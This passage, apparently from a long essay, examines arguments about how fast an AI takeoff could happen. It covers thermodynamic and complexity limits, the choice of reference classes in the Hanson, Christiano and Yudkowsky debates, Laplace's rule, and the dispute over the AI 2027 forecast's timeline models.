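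A test like this can only rank the shapes that someone puts into it. Two of Epoch AI's eight could have shown a slowdown, but none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling, so the result is good evidence that progress had sped up but little evidence about whether a plateau is coming. Anyone running such a test should include at least one exponential and one sigmoid, whether they expect continued growth or a plateau, and should write down the shapes and the test period before looking at the held-back data.

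## Test appeals to entropy and other ultimate limits

People who can't find a ceiling on AI progress in the data sometimes look for one in physics or mathematics. Sceptics argue that a law of nature rules out growth without limit, and that a takeoff is growth without limit, so there will be no takeoff. The first premise is true, but the second is false for most forecasts, because AI could go far beyond human ability and then stop improving. To rule out a takeoff this way, a sceptic has to show that the ceiling is close to the human level.

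Enthusiasts make the opposite argument, that AI will far surpass people, and quickly, because the physical limits on computing are far above the human brain. Their premise is probably true too, but a distant limit doesn't imply fast progress towards it. Light is about 300,000 times as fast as the fastest aeroplane, yet the airspeed record has stopped rising.

Both arguments go straight from the position of the ceiling to what happens on the way there. Three questions help to fill the gap:

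- Does the law apply to a system that takes in energy and data from outside?
- Does the limit fall within the range of ability in dispute?
- Would growth reach the limit within the period in dispute?

### What it costs to erase a bit

Most physical versions of the argument rely on entropy, which measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer knows about it. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so something else must gain entropy to make up for it, and the surroundings do so by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

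energy per erased bit = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum.

Comparing brains and chips with this bound requires estimates of how much computing they do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) provides the table's figure for the brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) provides the figures for AI chips and for the Landauer limit, and assumes that each operation erases about ten bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) provides the estimate for the best possible conventional chip, meaning one built with CMOS, the standard technology of today's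 chips.

| | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Best possible conventional chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On these figures, the brain uses between 6,000 and 600,000 times the minimum energy. The comparison is rough, because the rows count operations of different precision and nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes instead that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. This result is based on 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and 128 erased bits per operation, which would take at least 2.4 of the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication. With 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of the range in the table, and ten erased bits per operation, the minimum would be 3 milliwatts,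 and the brain's 3 watts would be about a thousand times that.

The low multiple looks like the outlier. The physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Biological systems can use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In another set of Open Philanthropy notes, Professor Kaplan compares using the limit to bound the brain's computation with using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The bound is valid and excludes some extreme views, but the true number could be far lower.

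Even a precise comparison would leave out how well a system uses its operations and how much energy it can get. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as a brain. With the chips in the table, it performs between ten thousand and a million times as many operations a second, despite being less energy-efficient.

### A car that needs no fuel

In his blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025), Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, calls the hopes for superintelligence "just as silly" as hopes for a car that needs no fuel. A footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity", which he doesn't define. If he means that intelligence becomes infinite, physics does rule that out, as Chalmers accepted for infinite doublings of speed, but few takeoff forecasts depend on it.

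The comparison would count against finite superintelligence if a machine could only become much more intelligent than people by creating order from nothing, as a perpetual motion machine would create work from nothing, but nobody has shown this. AI data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and give off the heat that the second law requires. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes intelligence, biological or artificial, as a "dissipative structure", the chemist Ilya Prigogine's term for an ordered system that maintains itself by exporting entropy. A refrigerator also creates order locally, by cooling its contents and warming the kitchen. The second law doesn't set a maximum on a superintelligence's intelligence, though it does set a minimum on the energy it would use, which could matter a great deal for cost and climate.

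Lawrence's post accompanied a mathematical paper, *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025), but none of the results listed in the paper concerns superintelligence, so they don't supply the missing proof. The paper starts from four axioms, the last of which isolates a set of variables from any outside observer. The sum of the variables' separate entropies stays fixed, and the system moves from a state in which they are fully correlated towards one in which they are independent. Lawrence derives how such a system moves and how its entropy relates to energy. An AI in training isn't isolated in this way, because it takes in data, and as it learns, its internal state becomes more correlated with the world the data came from.

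He acknowledges the gap, writing that the work is "clearly still a long way from its destination". Yet he has "no doubt" that the promise of superintelligence is silly, so his confidence can't come from the paper. A version of his argument would hold for an AI that received electricity but no new observations. However long it thought, it couldn't discover facts that its existing data didn't determine. That is a good reply to anyone who imagines an isolated AI working out all of science, but AI companies run experiments all the time.

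### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who works on machine learning and graphics chips, made a much more detailed argument in the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows in practice, hardware can improve another million-fold after AI matches the brain, and an intelligence explosion could make that improvement happen quickly. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware will have little room left to improve once AI catches up, and takeoff will be slower. Cannell concluded that the brain was probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for its size, and that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100.

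His estimate was much closer to the limit than the table's because he added other energy requirements to Landauer's minimum. He argued that a bit needs up to 50 times as much energy to switch reliably, that synapses multiply with noisy analogue signals that need thousands of times more, and that wires lose energy along every nanometre. In April 2023 another LessWrong user, DaemonicSigil, objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable. It could also multiply digitally, for which the minimum is about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with the 6,000 or so in Cannell's estimate. And moving a bit doesn't erase it, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

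Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy that a "reversible" computer would recover, and he agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. Leaving reversible computers out of a near-term forecast is reasonable. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), physicists in the relevant field regard them as a non-starter. But the missing qualifier matters, because people treat an appeal to thermodynamics as almost as certain as a mathematical proof, and an estimate of what engineers can build is less certain than that.

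A prize contest then tested Cannell's physics. One entrant calculated that a real coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the roughly 10 femtojoules that Cannell had treated as a minimum. This refutes the supposed law, but it doesn't show that chips can do as well, because the cable is far too thick for a chip. The organiser had at first found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*). By July 2023, the organiser had gone from very sympathetic to Cannell's view to "much more skeptical" (*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*).

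Cannell's conclusion about chips was nevertheless roughly right. Ho and colleagues, who include one of the prizewinners, used a different method and found that conventional chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023.

This implies a slow takeoff only if efficiency per joule is what limits AI, and Cannell hasn't shown that. One reader commented under *Brain Efficiency* that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but planes cross the Atlantic faster because they burn far more fuel. Another suggested, in reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Electricity is cheap compared with skilled labour. A machine that matched a person while using a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Better software could also raise intelligence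 without changing the hardware, and Cannell describes his own case against large software gains as "softer and less quantitative".

Cannell's argument works better against the scenario he mainly had in mind, in which a near-future AI improves by orders of magnitude in as little as a few days (Cannell 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*). Nobody builds chip factories in days, so such an AI would have to find nearly all its gains in software. Cannell expected "crazy transformative" progress leading to a singularity in about 2048, so a reader who cites him against takeoff in general is claiming more than he did.

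### Limits from the environment

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that our environment "puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be" and is now the bottleneck. As evidence, he cited feral children, who never acquire language, and people with very high IQs, most of whom neither solve great problems nor take over the world.

Yudkowsky, in a reply that MIRI published, asked why Chollet's argument doesn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and humans got past the chimpanzees' limits partly by changing theirs. He added that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what machines could do, because Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Chollet's argument would be decisive if the environment kept every mind close to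 the human level and a more capable mind couldn't change that environment. His examples show that intelligence needs a suitable environment, which is a much weaker claim.

Yudkowsky accepts that AI has ultimate limits, since no mind can expand faster than light or use more matter than exists. He uses the name "bounded, therefore harmless" for the fallacy of concluding from such limits that AI is safe. A supernova's heat is also finite, but a fireproof suit wouldn't protect anyone from it.

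Some of his counterexamples also prove less than they may seem. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It learned that quickly because a computer can play millions of games against itself, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. He also cites world economic output against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. That refutes the claim, but an economy that grows by a few percent a year is not evidence for a fast takeoff.

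Chollet and Yudkowsky were closer on bottlenecks than the rest of their exchange suggests. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling, but he allowed that making researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* thought bottlenecks were the only valid argument in Chollet's essay. Settling that part of the dispute requires estimates for the growth model, and no ultimate limit can replace them.

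### Problems that get hard too quickly

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the work required by known exact methods can grow exponentially with the number of cities. Some sceptics infer that even vastly more computing power would let AI solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and so would give it little extra power in the world.

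*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists this argument's premises and disputes nearly all of them. The theorems are mostly about finding exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need to do. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games, and in about 99.8% of five-game matches.

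The writer Ramez Naam illustrated the argument with a calculation. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could do twice as much work, enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the designers. That is only 70% of the AI's own level, so the process would stop. Gwern points out that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, while a real AI could use more chips or take longer.

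The argument would be decisive if people already performed close to the best achievable level on the tasks that bring power. Complexity theory can't show this, because its limits apply to people and machines alike. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, machines wouldn't need to solve every hard problem efficiently and would only need better rules of thumb than people's imperfect ones. This answers the claim that mathematics has ruled out powerful AI, but it doesn't establish a rate of progress. In weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples, the growing difficulty absorbs most of the benefit of faster computers, and one has to measure how much it absorbs in each field.

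### High ceilings and fast growth

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes an estimate Yudkowsky once made that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, which is within the range the table implies. He concluded that people could *in principle* build an AI much more efficient than a brain. That is a reasonable conclusion from such a large gap, but using the same figure to predict when such an AI will arrive or how quickly it will improve would be the opposite mistake.

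Forethought made the most careful estimate of how much room AI has to grow. It estimated that better software could multiply AI's effective computing power by about 10¹², better chips by 10⁶, and more chips by 10⁵ without using energy from space. Together these multiply to 10²³. The software figure is the least certain. Writing before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. That comparison accounts for a factor of 10⁵, and the rest comes from an estimate of how much better a learner could be than a human brain. If training GPT-6 took a thousand times fewer operations than Forethought assumed, the total is also a thousand times smaller.

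Forethought also says that progress could slow long before it reaches these limits, and a debater who quotes 10²³ as evidence of a fast takeoff leaves out that warning. Current chips are about three million times less energy-efficient than the Landauer limit allows. According to Ho and colleagues, chips' energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, so even without a slowdown, reaching the limit would take about 58 years. AI might speed this up enormously, but the size of the gap is no evidence that it will.

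The mirror argument would be decisive if returns to research stayed high most of the way to the limit and no slow physical process held them back. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AIs much better very quickly. But it says "We don't know for sure" whether enough of those AIs could then build radical new physical technology in a couple of years.

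### A limit argument that works

Suppose someone on a forum claims that AI will make conventional chips a million times more energy-efficient within ten years. Ho and colleagues give a good reason to reject this. They added up the least energy a chip must use in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current, and got the 200-fold ceiling, which they hoped was accurate to within a factor of ten.

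The ceiling is on operations per joule, so giving chips more electricity or data doesn't raise it. It also falls well inside the disputed range, since even a ceiling ten times higher would allow only a 2,000-fold gain. A million-fold gain in ten years means doubling every six months. At that rate, chips would go from their 2023 level to the 200-fold ceiling in under four years, and to a 2,000-fold ceiling in five and a half.

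The forecaster could still drop the word "conventional" and predict gains from reversible computing, which Ho and colleagues did not analyze. The forecaster could also switch from efficiency to the total amount of computing, which companies can raise by building more chips. Either would be a new claim, and the 200-fold ceiling would not count against it.

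## Choose comparison cases and say why

Trend lines and physical limits don't settle how fast takeoff would be, so people often argue from past cases. One person compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Another compares it with early humans, who went from being one more kind of ape to dominating the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards. Both can describe their cases accurately and still reach opposite forecasts, because the forecasts depend mostly on which case they chose.

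### One case, several groups

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers and marathon runners of her age die at different rates, and there may be too few people who do both for reliable statistics. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The estimated chance of a single event depends on which set of past cases, or reference class, you compare it with, and the statistics don't show which set is right. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but here two narrow classes have them and give different estimates.

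More data is only of limited help in choosing comparison cases. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. People debating takeoff are predicting an individual case, unlike an insurer with many customers.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made reference classes part of practical forecasting. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they contrasted an internal approach, which works from the details of the case, with an external one, which starts from the outcomes of similar cases. They later renamed these the inside and outside views.

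In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he stumbled on the difference between the inside and outside views. He was leading a team writing a school textbook, and after about a year he asked everyone how much longer it would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke and recommends using that view only as a starting point for further adjustment.

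The 1977 report shows how to make the adjustment. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can usually tell which of two manuscripts will sell better, and is right 80% of the time, the report scores the editor's foresight at 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the distance from the average:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

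Even when predicting a book's sales, the forecaster has to choose between classes. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, while hardback novels are plentiful but very mixed. Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia. Takeoff looks much more like the leukaemia problem than like predicting a novel's sales. Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested their procedure. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a later forecasting project that tested an hour of training that included the outside view.

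### Growth modes against the origin of humans

In reference-class tennis, each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own, and neither gives a reason for choosing between them. In a 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky listed three signs of it: everyone has a different favourite class, the new case differs from the members of the class more than those members differ from one another, and people cite the class to close the discussion, as if things always turned out that way. His earliest example is Socrates' argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must survive in the underworld.

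Yudkowsky had a long exchange of this kind with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, later published as a book. Hanson opened it with tools that people use to improve other tools, a kind of feedback that has contributed to growth throughout history. His main comparison was with earlier changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. In his essay for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), he wrote that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, then sped up during the Industrial Revolution until it doubled about every 15. Another 60-fold change like that one would bring the doubling time down to three months. In Hanson's fuller model, which includes the earlier change from hunting to farming, each jump is more than a hundredfold, so the next doubling time would be less than eight weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming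 Bias), he expects such a change to come within a century or so and to take less than five years.

Yudkowsky compared AI with the origin of human intelligence. Natural selection shaped primates for millions of years, and then a fairly small change in their brains produced a species that could build cities and nuclear reactors. On this comparison, one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected the economy to speed up more or less as a whole.

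Hanson and Yudkowsky both predicted fast change, so Hanson's outside view is an odd argument to cite against takeoff. Both also relied on very few cases, with Hanson using two changes of growth mode and Yudkowsky using only the origin of human intelligence. The early economic figures are poor too, since at least one popular series estimates output by multiplying guesses about population by a constant income per person. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that people, including Hanson, rarely measure systematically how well their models fit such noisy data.

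### Smooth technologies against abrupt jumps

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who thought takeoff would probably be slow by his own output-doubling test. In the published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they trade comparisons but sometimes also give reasons for them.

Christiano compared AI with technologies that attract a lot of money and effort, most of which improve gradually. He argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already be changing the world. Yudkowsky answered with cases in which the almost-finished version achieved very little. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was nearly critical but useless as a power source. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower aircraft. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near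 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

These examples refute a general rule that 95% of the technology brings at least 10% of the impact. They don't show how often the rule fails, because Yudkowsky chose them as cases where it fails.

The discussion of chimpanzees was more productive, because Christiano gave a reason for setting that comparison aside. Natural selection wasn't optimizing apes for usefulness, he argued, so usefulness could jump as a side effect of something else. AI companies do try to make AI useful, so he expected them to pick up the gains along the way. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said a difference between evolution and engineering may weaken the comparison with apes, but it isn't evidence that AI will improve smoothly. He also argued that, since evolution adds only a few genes at a time and humans gained a great many abilities at once, there must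 be small changes to a mind that bring very broad ability. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that AI researchers will find one before lesser systems have spread through the economy.

Readers then found two problems with Christiano's comparison class. He had said that big jumps are rare in crowded fields, but whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers started, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but far fewer were working on heavier-than-air machines. Christiano replied that one should look at the share of *all* technological progress that comes abruptly, which he thought was small. He had also believed that a one-year doubling of output without an earlier four-year doubling would break every historical precedent. A reader pointed to two much slower cases with the same ratio, around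 the time people took up farming. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he doubted the data.

He gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, about a 30% chance, so the two disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests. They eventually agreed on a bet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, complained that the debate, including his own writing, had been "frustratingly much reference class tennis and frustratingly little gears-level modelling". Gears-level models describe how the parts of a process affect one another. Kokotajlo also thought that world output was the wrong thing to argue about, because people could lose the ability to prevent a disaster before growth sped up.

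In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, published earlier that year, he had criticized how people used the term. They applied it to extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias, and feeling that something sounds like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both included one well-known forecasting model. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he objected that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference classes. He recommended naming the specific method instead. Readers learn almost nothing from "on the outside view, takeoff is unlikely," but they can judge how much weight to give "this sounds like science fiction to me."

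Yudkowsky replied that people would simply start calling their favourite analogies "reference class forecasting". He said the experiments that support the outside view involve new cases of the same kind as the old ones, such as predicting how late this year's Christmas presents will be from how late they were in earlier years. Another reader answered that this is a matter of degree, since even treating this year as similar to the last ten is a judgement. That seems right, but the degree matters a lot, because a person's last ten Christmases have far more in common with each other than AI has with either aeroplanes or apes.

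### Counting the jumps

The research group AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in technological progress. It collected records for nearly forty measures of technology, including the size of ships, the span of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and looked for single steps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten events that each produced a clear jump worth more than a century of such progress. They include the launch of the steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the measures had at least one such jump, though the great majority of new records were ordinary improvements.

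This count is much better than trading examples, because it includes measures that never jumped. But AI Impacts picked many of the measures because someone suspected a jump, so, as the group warned, a third is at best an upper bound for technology in general. The result also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Anyone applying the count to AI has to say which measure they mean, because a test score might jump while revenue rises smoothly.

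The count doesn't quite test Christiano's claim either. He expected jumps mainly in small or neglected fields, so a fair test would use only measures that many well-funded teams were trying to improve. By 2026, AI certainly had many such teams.

### Electricity, a new species or an industrial revolution

The best-known recent comparison on the gradual side comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They group AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They expect its transformative effects to take decades, because invention, product development and adoption each happen at a different pace. They also reject fast takeoff.

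These cases all involve slow adoption by people and organisations, so electricity is a good comparison for a claim about hospitals or law firms. It is a much weaker one for a claim about research inside an AI company, where developers can adopt a new tool the week they build it. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in well under two years, while factories switched to electric motors far more slowly.

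People who compare AI with a new species focus instead on the possibility that AI will come to act on its own and do every kind of mental work, including designing its successors. If it did, the history of electricity would be a poor guide, because electric motors couldn't design better ones. But the two sides disagree about whether AI will develop these abilities, so the comparison can't be used to show that it will.

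People on both sides cite the industrial revolution. Hanson uses it as a case of the growth rate rising 60-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to illustrate how little anyone can foresee, since trying to predict electricity or computers at its start would have been futile. Both uses are reasonable, so specifying a reference class requires naming a historical event and saying which feature of it is expected to recur.

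Some writers want to drop the old comparisons. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that AI policy is in an "analogy trap" because it treats AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They describe some AI systems as new centres of power. Their own title is an analogy, which suggests that analogies are hard to avoid. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be right, but the reason people like the essay doesn't affect whether electricity is a good comparison.

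By November 2026 the normal-technology position relied less on the comparison with electricity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change, but they say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to test how well AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Those results apply to particular models and could go out of date quickly, but we would learn more about takeoff from repeating such tests than from another argument about electricity.

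Kapoor and colleagues' discussion of medicine is a good model for using a comparison. They accept that clinical trials are a bottleneck, since new drugs have always needed years of them, but they also ask what keeps the trials slow and whether better methods or different rules could shorten them. Without those questions, one might conclude from the history alone that AI can't speed up cures by much.

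### When the process itself is new

Yudkowsky argues that past cases mislead when the process that produced them changes. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he considers extending Moore's law to a time when minds running on computers design the chips. Even human minds running at a million times normal speed would do ten million years of thinking in ten years. Someone who extends the graph would still expect chips to become only about a hundred times faster in those ten years, assuming speed doubles every eighteen months. Yudkowsky takes a "weak" inside view, predicting faster progress than that but not how much faster. He admits that he doesn't know how to take the disagreement further.

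He has a good point about the graph, because Moore's law came from human designers. But progress could be faster than Moore's law and still be much too slow for a takeoff of weeks, and a qualitative argument can't show that it would be fast enough.

In the 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky contrasted reference-class tennis with his conversations with Nick Bostrom about how particular designs would work. A commenter replied that this was just another way to win at tennis, because anyone can declare that AI belongs to the class of things best understood by studying their details, and then ignore every past case. The commenter was right that reasoning from details has its own track record, and it worked badly for Kahneman's team.

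The reply doesn't show that past cases always predict better than a mechanism, though. In the early 1940s, the record of chemical explosives would have been a terrible guide to the power of an atomic bomb. Physicists did much better by calculating from the mechanism, because they had measured the important quantities. The corresponding quantity for a software takeoff is the returns to research, and published estimates of it still fall on both sides of the threshold. A mechanism deserves weight in proportion to how well people have measured it. The 1977 procedure weights the editor's hunch about a book in the same way.

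One LessWrong reader suggested a way to connect the two kinds of reasoning. The members of a natural reference class usually share some constraint, and past cases are evidence of how tight that constraint is. Christiano's class, for example, depends on investors noticing valuable opportunities before anyone can make a huge leap. Yudkowsky thinks investors often miss them, so the two could look for evidence about investors instead of debating the Wright brothers.

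### The same years, counted from two dates

A number can hide the choice of class very well. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, estimates the chance that something will happen on the next occasion. If it has happened s times on n occasions:

chance next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

We can apply this formula to the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% next year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth. That has never happened, so s is 0. AI became a research field in 1956, 70 years ago, which gives 1/72, or about 1.4%. But modern AI arguably began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That was 14 years ago, which gives 1/16, or about 6%.

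The second estimate is four and a half times the first, although no facts about AI or the economy have been added. The rule gives a chance of 10/(n + 11) for at least one such year in the next ten, so the ten-year estimates are 12% and 40%.

The higher figure also comes mostly from an assumption. Laplace's rule gives every event a 50% chance before there are any data. Someone applying it at the end of 2012 would have put a 50% chance on world output growing by more than 30% in 2013, which nobody believed. After 14 years without such growth, the estimate has fallen to 6%, but it is still inflated by that unrealistic starting point. Counting from 1956 also starts at 50%, but the starting point matters less because there are more years of data.

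Either date is defensible. Starting in 2012 limits the comparison to years that share a method with today's AI, while starting in 1956 adds earlier years that share only its ambition. But people who expect explosive growth expect it once AI can do most human work, which it couldn't do in any of those years. The rule is therefore of little use for estimating how likely explosive growth would be *if* AI got that far.

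### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down several classes before working out what any of them implies, and ask someone who disagrees to add one.
2. For each class, state the causal feature that its members share with the case in dispute. Drop any class for which you can't name one.
3. Give each class a weight according to how much that feature matters and how good the data are, and only then work out the answers.
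4. Adjust the result for what you know about the mechanism, and say how far you trust that knowledge.

The next table uses the first two steps to estimate the chance that growth exceeds 30% in at least one of the next ten years. Three rows use Laplace's rule. The row for growth modes takes Hanson's prediction of a change within about a century and spreads the probability evenly over ten decades.

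| Class | Feature it shares with the next decade | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1776, when James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work | People and firms take time to adopt a powerful technology | 4% |
| Changes of growth mode | A new way of producing things can speed up the whole economy | 10% |
| Years since 1956 | Researchers are trying to automate thinking | 12% |
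| Years since 2012 | Companies are training neural networks on fast-growing computing power | 40% |

Two people who each picked a favourite row could differ by a factor of ten. Suppose instead that a sceptic gives half the weight to the steam engine row, a fifth each to growth modes and the years since 1956, and a tenth to the years since 2012. The result is about 10%. If an enthusiast gives half the weight to the years since 2012 and divides the rest equally among the other rows, the result is about 24%, so the two still disagree, but by much less than a factor of ten.

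For the last step, they can use the correction from the editor's forecast, though it was designed for quantities such as sales and is only a rough guide to probabilities. Suppose the enthusiast's reasoning about mechanism leads to 80% and the sceptic's to 1%, and both give such reasoning a reliability of 0.3. The enthusiast ends up at 24 + 0.3 × (80 − 24), or about 41%, and the sceptic at about 7%. With the sceptic's weights, the enthusiast would have reached 31%. The choice of classes accounts for about 10 of the 34 points between them, and their views of the mechanism account for the other 24, so they should spend most of their time discussing the mechanism.

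## A worked case: the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to explain both how a takeoff would happen and when. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. His co-authors included Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative and did much of the work on dates. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks.

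In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast's authors replied, paid titotal for finding mistakes, rebuilt their model and graded their own predictions, so readers can follow this dispute much further than most.

### Several forecasts under one name

Two of the story's research supplements matter here. The timelines forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading company do, but much faster and more cheaply. The takeoff forecast estimated how quickly AI would advance from there to superintelligence. It set out milestones along the way and estimated how much each would speed up research.

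Lifland and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the time-horizon method, they took an 80% horizon of 15 minutes from METR's data, assumed it would double in 4.5 months, and calculated when it would reach the level a superhuman coder needs, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. Each gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The simulation then sped up progress further as AI began to help with research. They preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work.

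"AI 2027 predicts" can therefore refer to at least four dates for the superhuman coder. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. The later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a median of August 2027 for the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs. The timelines model's output for Lifland was December 2028, and his own median, after allowing for unknown mistakes in the model, was 2030.

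These dates are consistent. The story followed the year the authors thought most likely, and when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. But on the front page, the authors called the scenario "our best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. In November 2025 they added a note there explaining that their medians had been later. Alexander had been clearer at the launch, in *Introducing AI 2027*, where he suggested thinking of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one.

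Titotal examined only the timelines forecast, so the objections, even if all of them are right, don't help settle the dispute over how fast AI would improve *after* the superhuman coder.

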